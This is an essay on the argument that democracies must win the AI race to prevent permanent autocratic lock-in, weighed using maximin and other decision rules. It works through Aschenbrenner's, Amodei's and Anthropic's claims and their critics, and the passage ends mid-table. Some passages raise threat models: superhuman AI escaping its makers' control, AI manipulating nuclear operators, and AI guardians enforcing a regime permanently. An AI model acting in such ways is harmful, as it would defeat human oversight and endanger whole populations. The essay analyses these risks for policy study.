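# Must Democracies Win the AI Race? The Worst-Case Argument from Authoritarian Lock-in

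## What is being claimed, and what is worst-case reasoning?

People who say democracies must win the AI race mean that democratic countries, and in practice the United States, have to build very powerful artificial intelligence before any autocracy does, because an autocracy that got there first might rule forever. They nearly always have China under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) in mind. By powerful AI they mean, roughly, AI that outperforms the best humans at most intellectual work. Some prefer the stronger word "superintelligence", for systems that would far exceed human ability in almost every field.

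Authoritarian lock-in is rule by an autocracy that nobody, inside or outside it, could ever reverse. No past dictatorship achieved it, because dictators have depended on soldiers, police and informers, who can refuse an order or join a coup. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), that superintelligence could end this dependence, because a single leader could command a perfectly obedient robotic army and police force while AI systems checked every citizen for disloyalty. The central disaster in the argument is rival lock-in, in which a foreign autocracy reaches powerful AI first and makes its rule irreversible.

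A decisive advantage is a lead in AI large enough for one state to overcome every other, including its nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner pictured sensors that could locate the quietest submarine and swarms of mouse-sized drones that would sabotage an enemy's missiles before anyone could launch them. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper against racing, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that military strength would have to jump suddenly, because rivals could keep pace with a gradual rise, and that the leader would have to be able to strip a nuclear power of its capacity to retaliate. Lock-in and decisive advantage can each exist without the other. A regime might make itself irremovable at home and still be unable to conquer its neighbours, and a state that could conquer everyone might leave them alone, as Aschenbrenner allowed that even the CCP might. The worst case, permanent autocracy everywhere,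 requires both.

### How the claim took shape

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history published by Transformer, traces American worry about losing to China in AI to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in the field by 2030. The early arguments were commercial and military. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would put American firms behind Chinese ones, and defence contractors invoked China when they asked for larger AI budgets. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some officials in the Biden administration came to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently.

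Aschenbrenner's chapter was the fullest public statement of that belief. He wrote that "the United States must win", and that the survival of freedom and democracy was at stake. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed with an article in the Washington Post on 25 July 2024. As Ma (2024) reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat*, Altman saw two possible futures. Either the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI, or authoritarians use it to cement their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He asked for tighter security, far more data centres and power plants, rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international norms.

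In October of that year Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long and mostly hopeful essay about what AI could do for health, poverty and peace. He called AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate" and proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to the same hardware. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that backed it. Amodei hoped this might produce an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position at the end of the Cold War, instead of lasting authoritarian rule.

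A month later the claim was taken up by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. The first of the ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is for a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report. Their definition of AGI combines two thresholds, since it describes systems that are "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain and that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A year later the commissioners made a similar case for quantum technology, using the same "whoever leads" wording and mentioning AI in parentheses, as Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to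 beat China* (2025) reports.

Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States, wrote that AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies me", and put AI companies, including his own, in the next tier of risk. In May his company, Anthropic, published *2028* (2026), a policy paper that describes two possible versions of 2028 and argues that democracies must lead.

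Donald Trump gave the shortest version of the claim on 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei called on the industry to slow down. When reporters in Ireland asked whether it should, Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, sided with him. Sacks accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer competitors (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

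Many of these people stand to gain from the policies they recommend. Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up; one official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. Transformer, which takes that story from the New Yorker, adds that Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after his essays appeared. The fund now manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that "distillation attacks", in which a lab harvests a competitor's outputs to train its own model, are illegal, and such a law would protect Anthropic's product. Such motives are a reason to check an argument, but they don't show that it is wrong. Companies' commercial interests also favour opposing policies. Strict controls on chip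 exports handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors, while Nvidia, which would like to sell the chips, calls the controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology.

### Three claims under one slogan

Anthropic and Nvidia can both talk of America winning and still disagree completely, because the slogan covers at least three different claims about what democracies should do.

Sprinting means developing powerful AI as fast as possible and accepting less safety work to do so. The commission's call for a race comes close to this. The commission asked for multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and a Pentagon priority rating for the equipment, and its recommendation contains nothing on safety. Trump went a little further when he told reporters that winning would itself help with the technology's dangers.

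Holding a lead is a different aim, and its advocates want the lead partly for the sake of safety. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that a two-month lead over China would leave no margin for caution. With a two-year lead, he argued, the United States could "cash in" part of it by stopping for perhaps six months at the most dangerous stage, or by turning a large share of its computers over to the problem of controlling the new systems. Anthropic wants democracies to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 and estimates the present gap at several months or more. Amodei's September proposal takes a similar view. He wants companies to pace their work while the democracies stay in front, as Kumari (2026) explains in *AI slow down*. On this view, a lead gives a country time for caution, and a country that races to the end leaves that time unused.

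A country can deny rivals the means to catch up without working faster at home. Anthropic argues that a shortage of advanced chips holds Chinese labs back, and that they stay close by smuggling chips, renting time on them in foreign data centres and distilling American models. It therefore recommends closing those routes and tightening controls on the machines that make chips. Officials in the second Trump administration have taken the opposite approach. Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack" and preferred Chinese AI on American chips to a China that learns to make its own. Two people who both say that America must win may therefore disagree about whether to sell chips to Chinese firms.

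Each claim needs its own defence. If the fear is rival lock-in, policies should be judged by how much less likely they make it, and a sprint is not obviously the best way to prevent it. Aschenbrenner himself warned that security at American labs was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms or the finished model. A sprint under those conditions would speed up both countries. Katzke and Futerman also distinguish racing to superintelligence from preserving a general technological advantage over China. In December 2024 they judged that the broader aim was still the dominant goal in American politics, and they argued that a country can pursue it without racing to superintelligence.

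In its 2026 paper, Anthropic also argues that calling the competition a "race", as the slogan does, wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. It expects a continuing contest over who has the most capable models, who puts them to use fastest at home, whose systems the rest of the world runs on, and whose politics stay stable through the upheaval. Anthropic warns in the introduction that China might overtake the United States, but in the detailed version of the bad scenario Chinese models are a few months behind. That scenario is grave, but it does not involve lock-in. In it, Chinese hackers have gained deeper access to critical infrastructure, the military balance has shifted towards China, and cheap Chinese AI is spreading through poorer countries.

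The difference matters because Aschenbrenner's version does need a point after which those behind can never catch up. He thought a lead of only months might be enough. Without such a point, a country that falls behind is harmed but can still recover, as in earlier contests between great powers. A defender of Anthropic's position could reply that automated repression might become irreversible inside China even if nobody wins outright. That is a real worry, but a US lead would not by itself remove it.

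### Options, circumstances and outcomes

The argument's urgency comes from the worst thing that could happen. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain, describes reasoning from the worst case precisely. It breaks a choice into three parts. An option is something the chooser can do. A circumstance is a fact that affects the result and that the chooser neither controls nor knows in advance. An outcome is the result of taking a given option in a given circumstance.

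Suppose a woman runs a food stall at a Saturday fair and must order her stock on Friday. She can order ice cream, soup, or some of each. The circumstance is Saturday's weather, and the outcome is her profit in dollars.

| She sells | Sunny day | Rainy day | Worst outcome | Largest regret | Expected value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 300 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 150 |
| Some of each | 220 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 140 |
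| Soup | 80 | 100 | 80 | 220 | 90 |

Under maximin, she ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Ice cream could earn her nothing and the mixture as little as 60, but soup never earns less than 80, so she sells soup.

Under minimax regret, she compares each option with the best choice in each circumstance and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. On a sunny day, ice cream is best at 300, so soup falls short by 220 and the mixture by 80. On a rainy day, soup is best at 100, so ice cream falls short by 100 and the mixture by 40. The mixture's largest shortfall is 80, compared with 100 for ice cream and 220 for soup, so she stocks some of each.

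An option's expected value is the average of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If sun and rain are equally likely, ice cream has an expected value of half of 300 plus half of 0, or 150, which is higher than that of soup or the mixture. Choosing by expected value means picking ice cream when the chance of sun is above about 43 per cent, soup when it is below about 22 per cent, and the mixture in between.

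Let u(a, s) be the value of option a in circumstance s, and p(s) the probability of s. Maximin picks the option with the highest min over s of u(a, s). Minimax regret picks the option with the lowest max over s of [max over b of u(b, s) − u(a, s)], where b ranges over all the options. Expected value picks the option with the highest sum, over all s, of p(s) × u(a, s).

Expected value is a sensible guide for the stallholder because she has weather records and trades every Saturday, so good days make up for bad ones. People turn to maximin when they have neither records nor repeated chances. Nobody has a record of how often countries build powerful AI or of what happens next, and Katzke and Futerman note that researchers remain divided over when superintelligence might arrive and how likely its makers are to lose control of it. Without agreed probabilities, two careful people can use different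 numbers in the same calculation and reach opposite conclusions. To use maximin, they need only rank the worst outcomes.

Worst-case reasoning is more appealing when a loss would be permanent. Suppose one wet Saturday with a freezer full of ice cream would make the woman lose her stall for good. Her usual average would then mislead her, because there would be no later Saturdays to make up the loss. She could still calculate an expected value by estimating everything she would have earned afterwards. But nobody knows what figure to put on a tyranny without end, and a large enough figure will dominate the calculation however small the probability. Many people would rather rule out the disaster than argue about its size.

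The drawback of maximin is that it ignores how unlikely the worst case is. A stallholder following the rule in a desert town where it rains once in ten years would still sell soup, earning 80 a day when she could have earned 300. Philosophers who defend the rule therefore attach conditions to its use.

Aschenbrenner, Altman and Amodei did not present their case as a maximin argument, so reading it that way is a reconstruction. Much of what they wrote is about likelihoods. Aschenbrenner, for instance, thought superintelligence would likely overcome nuclear deterrents. The worst-case reading fits their most persuasive passages, such as Altman's denial of any third option and Aschenbrenner's warning that losing the race would be to "risk it all". Read this way, the argument can also withstand doubt about the probabilities, since someone who thinks rival lock-in improbable may still refuse to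 risk it.

But the result depends on which circumstances go into the table. Suppose the soup urn has a faulty valve that might scald a customer and cost the woman 500 dollars. The worst outcome for soup is now −500, and so is the worst outcome for the mixture, because both need the urn. Ice cream still earns nothing at worst, so under maximin she now sells ice cream, the option she had ranked last. This holds however rarely such valves fail. Rival lock-in is one ruinous column in the table for AI, and Aschenbrenner's chapter contains several others: a world war, superhuman systems that their makers cannot control, and whoever holds superintelligence crushing all opposition, a temptation he thought anyone would find hard to resist.

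## How does the argument run, and how strong is each step?

The argument that democracies must win the AI race has six steps.

1. Powerful AI may come soon.
2. The first state to have it may gain a decisive advantage over all others, because AI speeds up the building of better AI.
3. Powerful AI frees an autocracy from its need for human enforcers, so its rule could become permanent.
4. The leading rival is an autocracy that is able to use AI in this way, and willing to.
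5. The world must avoid this outcome at almost any cost.
6. Only getting to powerful AI first prevents it.

The argument concludes that democracies must win the AI race. Steps 1 to 4 describe a danger, step 5 is a judgement about how bad it is, and step 6 is a claim about the remedy. Advocates seldom spell out all six.

The words "may" and "could" matter because uncertainty compounds across the steps. If each of the first four steps has an even chance of being true, given that the steps before it are true, the chance that all four hold is one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. An expected-value calculation uses that probability and maximin does not, so doubts about a single step weaken the argument much more as a forecast than as a worst case.

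### Amodei's case against autocracies

Amodei makes the fullest statement of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, the January 2026 essay in which he named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States. He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear somewhere in the world around 2027 and work ten times as fast as everyone else. In one section, he discusses what a dictator who owned this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could do.

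On step 1, Amodei thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away and saw a very strong chance of it within a few years. He pointed to a decade of steady gains as companies added computing power, and to Anthropic's own engineers, who were handing much of their coding to AI. He also wrote that progress might be much slower than he imagined. By September, Amodei was reporting in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He sells these systems, so he has a motive to talk up their prospects, but step 1 requires only a real possibility, and the argument's critics mostly dispute other steps.

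Amodei's plan for staying ahead also depends on powerful AI coming soon. He wants to keep advanced chips from China, but in a footnote he doubts that this could hold China back for more than a few years, because it would eventually build its own. If powerful AI arrived in 2040, a lead that depended on denying chips might have run out long before. He would still oppose selling chips in that case, because he thinks sales only help China along.

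Amodei names four tools that he thinks favour autocracies, though he accepts that some have legitimate uses in defence. The first is fully autonomous weapons. A swarm of millions or billions of armed drones, with powerful AI on board and a more powerful system coordinating them, might defeat any army in the world and could also follow every citizen around. The second is AI surveillance, with which a government could probably break into any computer system and make sense of everything it found. It could list everyone who disagreed with it, including people who had never said so openly, and crush small pockets of disloyalty before they grew. The third is AI propaganda, which could give each person an AI companion that learned about them for years and gradually shaped their opinions. Amodei thinks this could amount to brainwashing, and he cites the hold that much weaker chatbots already have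 over some users. The fourth is an AI strategic adviser that could plan diplomacy and war and work out how best to use the other tools. Amodei calls it a "virtual Bismarck", after the Prussian statesman who unified Germany.

Surveillance and propaganda work best on people a regime already governs, while drones and strategic advice are useful both at home and abroad. The argument therefore combines two dangers, permanent repression and foreign conquest, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

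Amodei then ranks the actors he fears. The CCP comes first because China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state, which it has used against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang. Democracies with advanced AI come next, since their governments might turn it on their own citizens. He worries less about autocracies that only host large data centres. They could seize the centres, but running someone else's models does not enable them to build better ones.

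The first of three objections Amodei answers is that nuclear weapons would deter a conqueror, however good its drones. He replies that powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. A conqueror might also rely on surveillance and propaganda alone, so that no single moment seemed to justify a nuclear response. Even if the weapons remained usable, he adds in a footnote, deterrence might fail because an attacker could bet that nobody would start a nuclear war over a drone swarm. He grants that all this may prove impossible and that deterrence may survive, "but it seems too high stakes to take a risk".

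That sentence is worst-case reasoning. Amodei concedes that the deterrent may hold and gives no estimate of how likely it is to fail, but bases his conclusion on how large the loss could be. Whether his premises justify this reasoning is a separate question.

The second objection is that defences would improve along with the weapons. Countries could use drones to stop drones, for example, and better security to stop better hackers. Amodei replies that only a country with comparably powerful AI could mount such defences. He also fears that if AI designs and trains its own successors, the leading country may pull further ahead and become very hard to catch.

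The third objection is that several powers might have powerful AI and hold each other in check. Amodei answers that the world could then split into autocratic blocs, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. No bloc could defeat the others, but each could repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI to resist with. This reply extends the danger to a world with several powers, but it also makes a democratic lead harder to defend as the remedy, because that lead would not by itself free the people inside an autocratic bloc.

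### Does a lead of some months become domination?

Step 2 requires a small lead to grow and the larger lead to defeat everyone else. Advocates have mostly argued that leads grow. Washington Post columnist Marc Thiessen made this case in September in *The AI danger that matters most?* (2026), citing Chris Brose, president of Anduril, which makes AI-driven weapons. Brose argues that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles during the Cold War, the United States could have caught up by building more of them. In AI, he says, better systems build better systems, so a country might lose a lead that is "never recoverable". Anthropic describes the mechanism in more detail. A lab with more computing power can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and the advantage compounds as AI takes over more of the research.

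A made-up example shows how self-improvement affects a lead. Suppose China follows the same path as the United States, three months behind. AI capability starts at 1 on some scale and doubles in eight months, then in four, then two, then one, because each generation speeds up work on the next.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Leader's multiple of the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
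| 12 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 14 | 8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 15 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

The difference in capability widens quickly, as Brose argues, but the delay stays at three months. The follower reaches 16 in month 18, three months after the leader did. Self-improvement alone therefore does not make a lead unrecoverable. To make it unrecoverable, the leader must either be able to improve faster than the follower does at the same level, for instance because it has more computing power, or use its three months to stop the follower. The follower may also shorten the delay by stealing or copying the leader's models.

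The United States currently has far more computing power than China. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. On those figures, a runaway lead is far more likely to be American than Chinese. Anthropic replies that the figures hold only if the United States enforces its export controls. That is a good argument for the controls, but it gives weaker support to the claim that any Chinese lead, however brief, would become a runaway one.

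It is harder to settle what the leader can do in three months. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that Amodei never explains how a lead becomes military domination. He calls this an "incomplete link chain", a term from competitive debating. He points out that different countries could lead in cyberattack, robotics, manufacturing and the use of AI in institutions. A top benchmark score is weak evidence that a military advantage is large enough to beat the other side's countermeasures, works outside the laboratory, or would last past the next model release. Drones also need minerals, factories, trained engineers and military units that can bring them to the battlefield.

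The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* puts the American lead in frontier models at two to three months and denies that any single threshold confers a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one. It argues that the economic gains go to the country that spreads AI through its industries first. China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. This argument only partly helps critics of the race, because if factories matter more than frontier models, a Chinese lead in models would be less frightening but an American lead would also offer less protection. Anthropic concedes a similar point, warning that China could make up for less intelligent models by adopting near-frontier systems faster.

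Advocates have two replies. Amodei argues that if powerful AI works ten times as fast as people, it can do two and a half years of their work in three months. Anthropic argues that new military capabilities "will not diffuse slowly", because when a model gets better at targeting, finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating swarms, the government that controls it can field the improvement in weeks. Both replies are more convincing for software than for hardware. A government can load a better targeting model onto drones it already owns, but a swarm of billions has to be built in factories, and Amodei's definition of powerful AI allows that the physical world may limit its speed. He also expects many of its effects on society to arrive a few years after the technology does.

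Cyberattack is therefore the most plausible way for a lead of months to matter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. This account comes from the company that sells the model, but the example does show that being a few months ahead can matter. It also shows defenders using the time to repair their software, after which the same attacks no longer work. Such an advantage is serious but temporary, and it falls well short of what would be needed to overcome a nuclear power.

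Some critics doubt that even overwhelming power would give a country control over others. In an analysis of the argument for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz thinks advocates usually conflate the claim that AI could in principle give one superpower a decisive advantage with the claim that a country could get that advantage soon enough to justify the effort. He notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed in all three to get the government it wanted. The people of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal use stone-age tools, so the technological gap between them and modern states is even larger, yet outsiders have not even managed to make peaceful contact with them.

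These cases are weaker evidence than they seem that a ruthless conqueror would fail. Mateusz is asking whether a country could impose its values without unacceptable moral harm, and he admits that nobody has much to gain from North Sentinel. A regime willing to kill anyone who resisted would not be bound by that moral limit. The American wars also ended partly because voters tired of losing soldiers, and a drone army would remove that pressure. His doubts about self-improvement are a stronger objection, because nobody knows under what conditions AI could keep improving itself, where the process would stop, or how much military power it would produce.

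Step 2 is therefore possible, but there is little evidence for it. No state has ever held the kind of lead it describes, and every argument on either side is an extrapolation. Amodei claims only that a decisive advantage might happen, so criticism of this sort does not refute him. But critics who think the chance is small have given reasons, and Amodei's case for disregarding them depends on how high the stakes are.

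### Could an autocracy's rule become permanent?

Totalitarian states have usually ended through war, internal resistance or a failed handover of power, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a survey by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The argument for permanence is that powerful AI could stop any of these from ending a regime.

Amodei's tools bear most directly on internal resistance. There is already some evidence of this in Xinjiang, where, Anthropic notes, Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and the monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that humans alone could not manage. That system makes each officer more effective, but it is far from replacing the police, who could in principle refuse to cooperate. Step 3 depends on AI that does the whole job, and the case for that is an argument about systems nobody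 has yet built.

Succession is a subtler problem, since a dictatorship must find new leaders who still believe in it. In a 2005 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a totalitarian state competing with freer ones has to let its future leaders learn from the outside world or fall dangerously behind, but that what they learn abroad may weaken their loyalty. He concluded that the great technological danger was anything that helped to solve the succession problem, and that the great political danger was movement towards world government, which would remove the outside world.

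Powerful AI might be the technology he feared. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a philosophy paper about which present events could shape the very long-term future, explains how this could happen, drawing on work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argued that an AI system tasked with enforcing a constitution could maintain and reproduce it indefinitely. Human guardians die, change their minds and raise children who disagree with them, but a digital guardian could store copies of itself in many places and compare them with the original to check that its goals had not changed. A dictator would then not need a loyal heir, because the AI would keep enforcing the same constitution after his death.

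The paper also describes how a regime could reach that point in stages. A dictator who was sure of power for only ten years might use that time to develop the means to stay for another twenty, and then acquire human-level AI during those twenty. A dictatorship may therefore not look permanent when it begins, which gives advocates a reason to worry early.

But the mechanism works only if the dictator's engineers can ensure that the AI keeps the goals it was given. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, which describes the same kind of institution, includes aligning the AI with the constitution as the first stage. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, and Amodei himself calls training these systems more an art than a science. If the engineers failed, the regime would be more likely to lose control of its AI than to lock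 in its rule. Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that it would obey the CCP. The charge is a little unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk misalignment and that, *even if* they avoided it, they would be able to dominate democracies militarily. Still, the two fears are in tension, because the harder it is to control powerful AI, the less likely it is that anyone could use it to rule forever.

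The remaining exit is war, which takes the argument back to step 2. A regime that has removed internal resistance and solved its succession still has neighbours, who may defeat it, outgrow it or show its people another way to live. The mechanism in *Beyond Existential Risk* applies to a global hegemon, a state with no rivals left. Caplan's dilemma also depends on rivals, because free countries make it hard for a totalitarian state to keep its successors loyal. If he is right, the survival of strong free states would do much to prevent permanent autocracy, even if they never became dominant. Amodei's fear of separate blocs assumes that AI surveillance and propaganda would cancel this effect. They might, but his only evidence is the power of the tools.

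Few estimates exist of how likely permanence is, and they measure slightly different things. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) put the chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years, and then last for a thousand or more, at 5 per cent. He offered this as a guess, as he recalled on Econlib (2008), and added that people who turn to world government to manage other catastrophes might bring about the greater threat of totalitarianism. *Beyond Existential Risk* rates lock-in this century as reasonably likely and at least as probable as human extinction, but it defines lock-in as any arrangement that the world is extremely unlikely ever to leave, including good ones. The Forethought article is more cautious. Its author is "not very confident" that such events will happen but thinks them likely enough to be worth trying to influence.

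None of this is evidence in the ordinary sense, because nobody can run the experiment and arguments about what machines could maintain for thousands of years have no track record. But step 3 is coherent. It explains how the usual causes of collapse might stop working, and critics of the race have spent much less effort on it than on step 2. It also depends less on the word "permanent" than it seems to, since a tyranny that lasted three centuries and then fell would still be a horror. Without permanence, though, advocates could no longer claim that the loss could never be repaired, and they would lose much of the reason for treating this danger differently from other terrible ones.

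### Would a repressive state also be a conquering one?

Step 4 is the claim that the rival is both able and willing. On ability, Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who think China would win if America slowed down misjudge what China can do. His title refers to the Soviet lead in long-range missiles that American politicians feared around 1960, which turned out not to exist. Anthropic's figures on chips support his view of China's present abilities, although Anthropic concludes that the United States must keep China in that position. Whether China is trying to build powerful AI at all is also disputed, but its willingness to conquer can be judged separately.

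Most of Amodei's evidence about the CCP concerns people it already rules. His main example from outside China is the Chinese-owned app TikTok, which he says the government is believed to use for propaganda. Anthropic adds that the CCP hacks foreign governments and companies, that Chinese military planners see AI as the way to overtake the American armed forces, and that the Chinese army already uses models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. These facts show a state preparing to fight a strong enemy, but they fit a plan to seize Taiwan or keep the United States out of China's region as well as they fit a plan to rule the world.

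Repression at home and conquest abroad don't always go together. Enver Hoxha's Albania repressed its people for four decades without conquering anyone, while Britain and France ruled large empires with elected parliaments at home. Mateusz found many official Chinese statements about leading in AI and using it to expand the country's economic, political and military strength, but no clear statement that the CCP meant to pursue an AI capable of world domination. He treats the two ambitions as different.

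Advocates can answer that intentions are the wrong thing to study. Conquest has meant losing soldiers and risking mutiny, and a government's past restraint may reflect those dangers more than its wishes. A leader with an obedient drone army would face neither, so the restraint might disappear. Intentions also change when leaders do, while a decisive advantage would pass to the next leader. This is a sound reason not to rely on China's present aims, but it applies to any state with such an army, whatever its constitution. If autocracies are especially dangerous, it must be because the checks on their leaders are weak.

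Amodei also answers that conquest is not essential to the argument, because permanent repression inside China would itself be a catastrophe. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a *Current Affairs* article, quotes his admission that the Chinese people are the ones most likely to suffer from AI-enabled repression, and calls this a strange reason to help the American government develop new weapons. This is a good objection, because American drones that could deter an invasion of Taiwan would do nothing for a dissident in Xinjiang. The article also calls Amodei's division of the world into democracies and autocracies childish, which is a less useful criticism, since the danger might be real even if the division is crude.

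Keeping chips from China, which Amodei recommends before anything else, might help people there, but he expects it to delay China by only a few years. If China will sooner or later have AI good enough to automate repression, whoever gets there first, then lock-in within China is a harm that comes with every option democracies have, including sprinting, and it gives no reason to prefer one over another. To count it in favour of winning, an advocate has to show that the winner could prevent it and would choose to. Conquest abroad is different, because a lead clearly can help prevent it. The worst-case argument therefore depends most on the part of step 4 with the least evidence.

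### At almost any cost, and only by being first

Advocates state step 5 most forcefully. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay opposing safety regulation, as Transformer records. Amodei writes of an "existential imperative" to stop the CCP from taking the lead. Few people would dispute that a permanent world dictatorship would be among the worst possible outcomes. The dispute is over "almost any cost", which Amodei himself does not accept without limits. In the same essay, he rejects the idea that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake, because it leads to a backlash, and he asks for modest rules on AI until there is stronger evidence of danger. He also says that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their enemies.

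So his January position treated uncertainty unevenly. He took uncertainty about the danger from a rival's AI as a reason to act, because the stakes were too high to trust the nuclear deterrent, but uncertainty about the danger from AI developers themselves as a reason to wait for evidence before restricting them. He had grounds for the distinction, mainly that bad regulation can make things worse and that chip controls are simple. But a bad arms race can make things worse too. By September he was treating the two dangers somewhat more alike and asking the whole industry to slow down.

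Step 6, as its advocates usually state it, is the weakest. If a decisive advantage exists, a democracy that gets it first can protect itself from conquest, so the step holds for that threat. If no such advantage exists, who comes first matters much less than whether the free countries stay strong enough to defend themselves, which they could do from a close second place. And if autocracies can lock in their rule at home behind a balance of power, coming first is not enough, because the winner must then do something about them. Mateusz complains that most advocates say only to get there before the rival and never describe what follows.

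Amodei goes further than most, writing that a coalition of democracies with a commanding lead could contain autocracies, limit their abuses of AI, and use its intelligence services to weaken them from the inside. He even suggests that autocracy may be a form of government people cannot accept once powerful AI exists. A Chinese government that read this would have reason to fear an American victory as much as Americans fear a Chinese one. The essay also leaves open how a coalition would impose such limits on a nuclear-armed state whose AI is only a year or two behind its own.

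## Does the argument meet the conditions for worst-case reasoning?

Amodei would not rely on the nuclear deterrent because he thought the stakes were too high to risk it. Refusing a risk makes sense when some other choice avoids it. The worst-case argument for racing is therefore strong if racing would remove the danger of rival lock-in, but if the danger remains whichever option the democracies choose, the worst case alone gives them no reason to prefer one option over another.

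### A race can be lost

The fairest test uses the advocates' own terms. Suppose that steps 1 to 4 of the argument might all be true, and count rival lock-in as the only disaster, leaving aside tyranny at home and loss of control of the AI. The democracies can race or hold back. They don't know whether racing would beat the rival or whether the rival would win anyway. (This treats the rival's effort as a fixed fact, like the weather, although a real rival may respond to what the democracies do.)

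| | Racing would beat the rival | Rival wins anyway | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | No rival lock-in | Rival lock-in | Rival lock-in |
| Hold back | Rival lock-in | Rival lock-in | Rival lock-in |

Both options have the same worst outcome, because a country that races can lose. Maximin therefore ends in a tie.

Maximin ignores probabilities, so the argument cannot rely on the natural reply that racing makes lock-in less likely. That reply may well be true, and it is probably what most advocates have in mind, but someone who sets probabilities aside so that an unlikely disaster counts in full cannot then use them to argue that racing is better.

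Maximin would favour racing if racing could not fail, because the "Rival wins anyway" column would then disappear. But the leading advocates don't claim that racing cannot fail, and Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both warn that China could still catch up.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Cass Sunstein (2024) quotes the social theorist Jon Elster, who was writing about nuclear power. Elster thought it rational, when probabilities are unknown, to "act as if the worst that can happen is bound to happen". He limited this advice to choices whose best outcomes are equally good, and the best outcomes of racing and holding back are not. But anyone who applied it to the race would assume that the rival would win even if they raced, and so would see no point in racing.

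Advocates of racing have a better argument that also needs no probabilities. Racing does as well as holding back if the rival wins anyway, and better if racing would beat the rival. Decision theorists call this weak dominance. Sunstein similarly advises choosing the option with an immeasurably better upside when two options have roughly equal downsides. This makes the case for racing a form of best-case reasoning, since it rests on what happens if the race goes well.

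Weak dominance also requires that racing cost nothing. If it costs even a little money, racing and losing is slightly worse than losing without having raced, and under maximin the democracies should not race. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a case with the same structure, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson invented in 1997. A lake seems to be dying, and nobody fully understands why. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm the animals that drink the water. Hansson assigns the death of the lake a value of −12 and the harm to the animals a value of −5.

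| | Treatment would save the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
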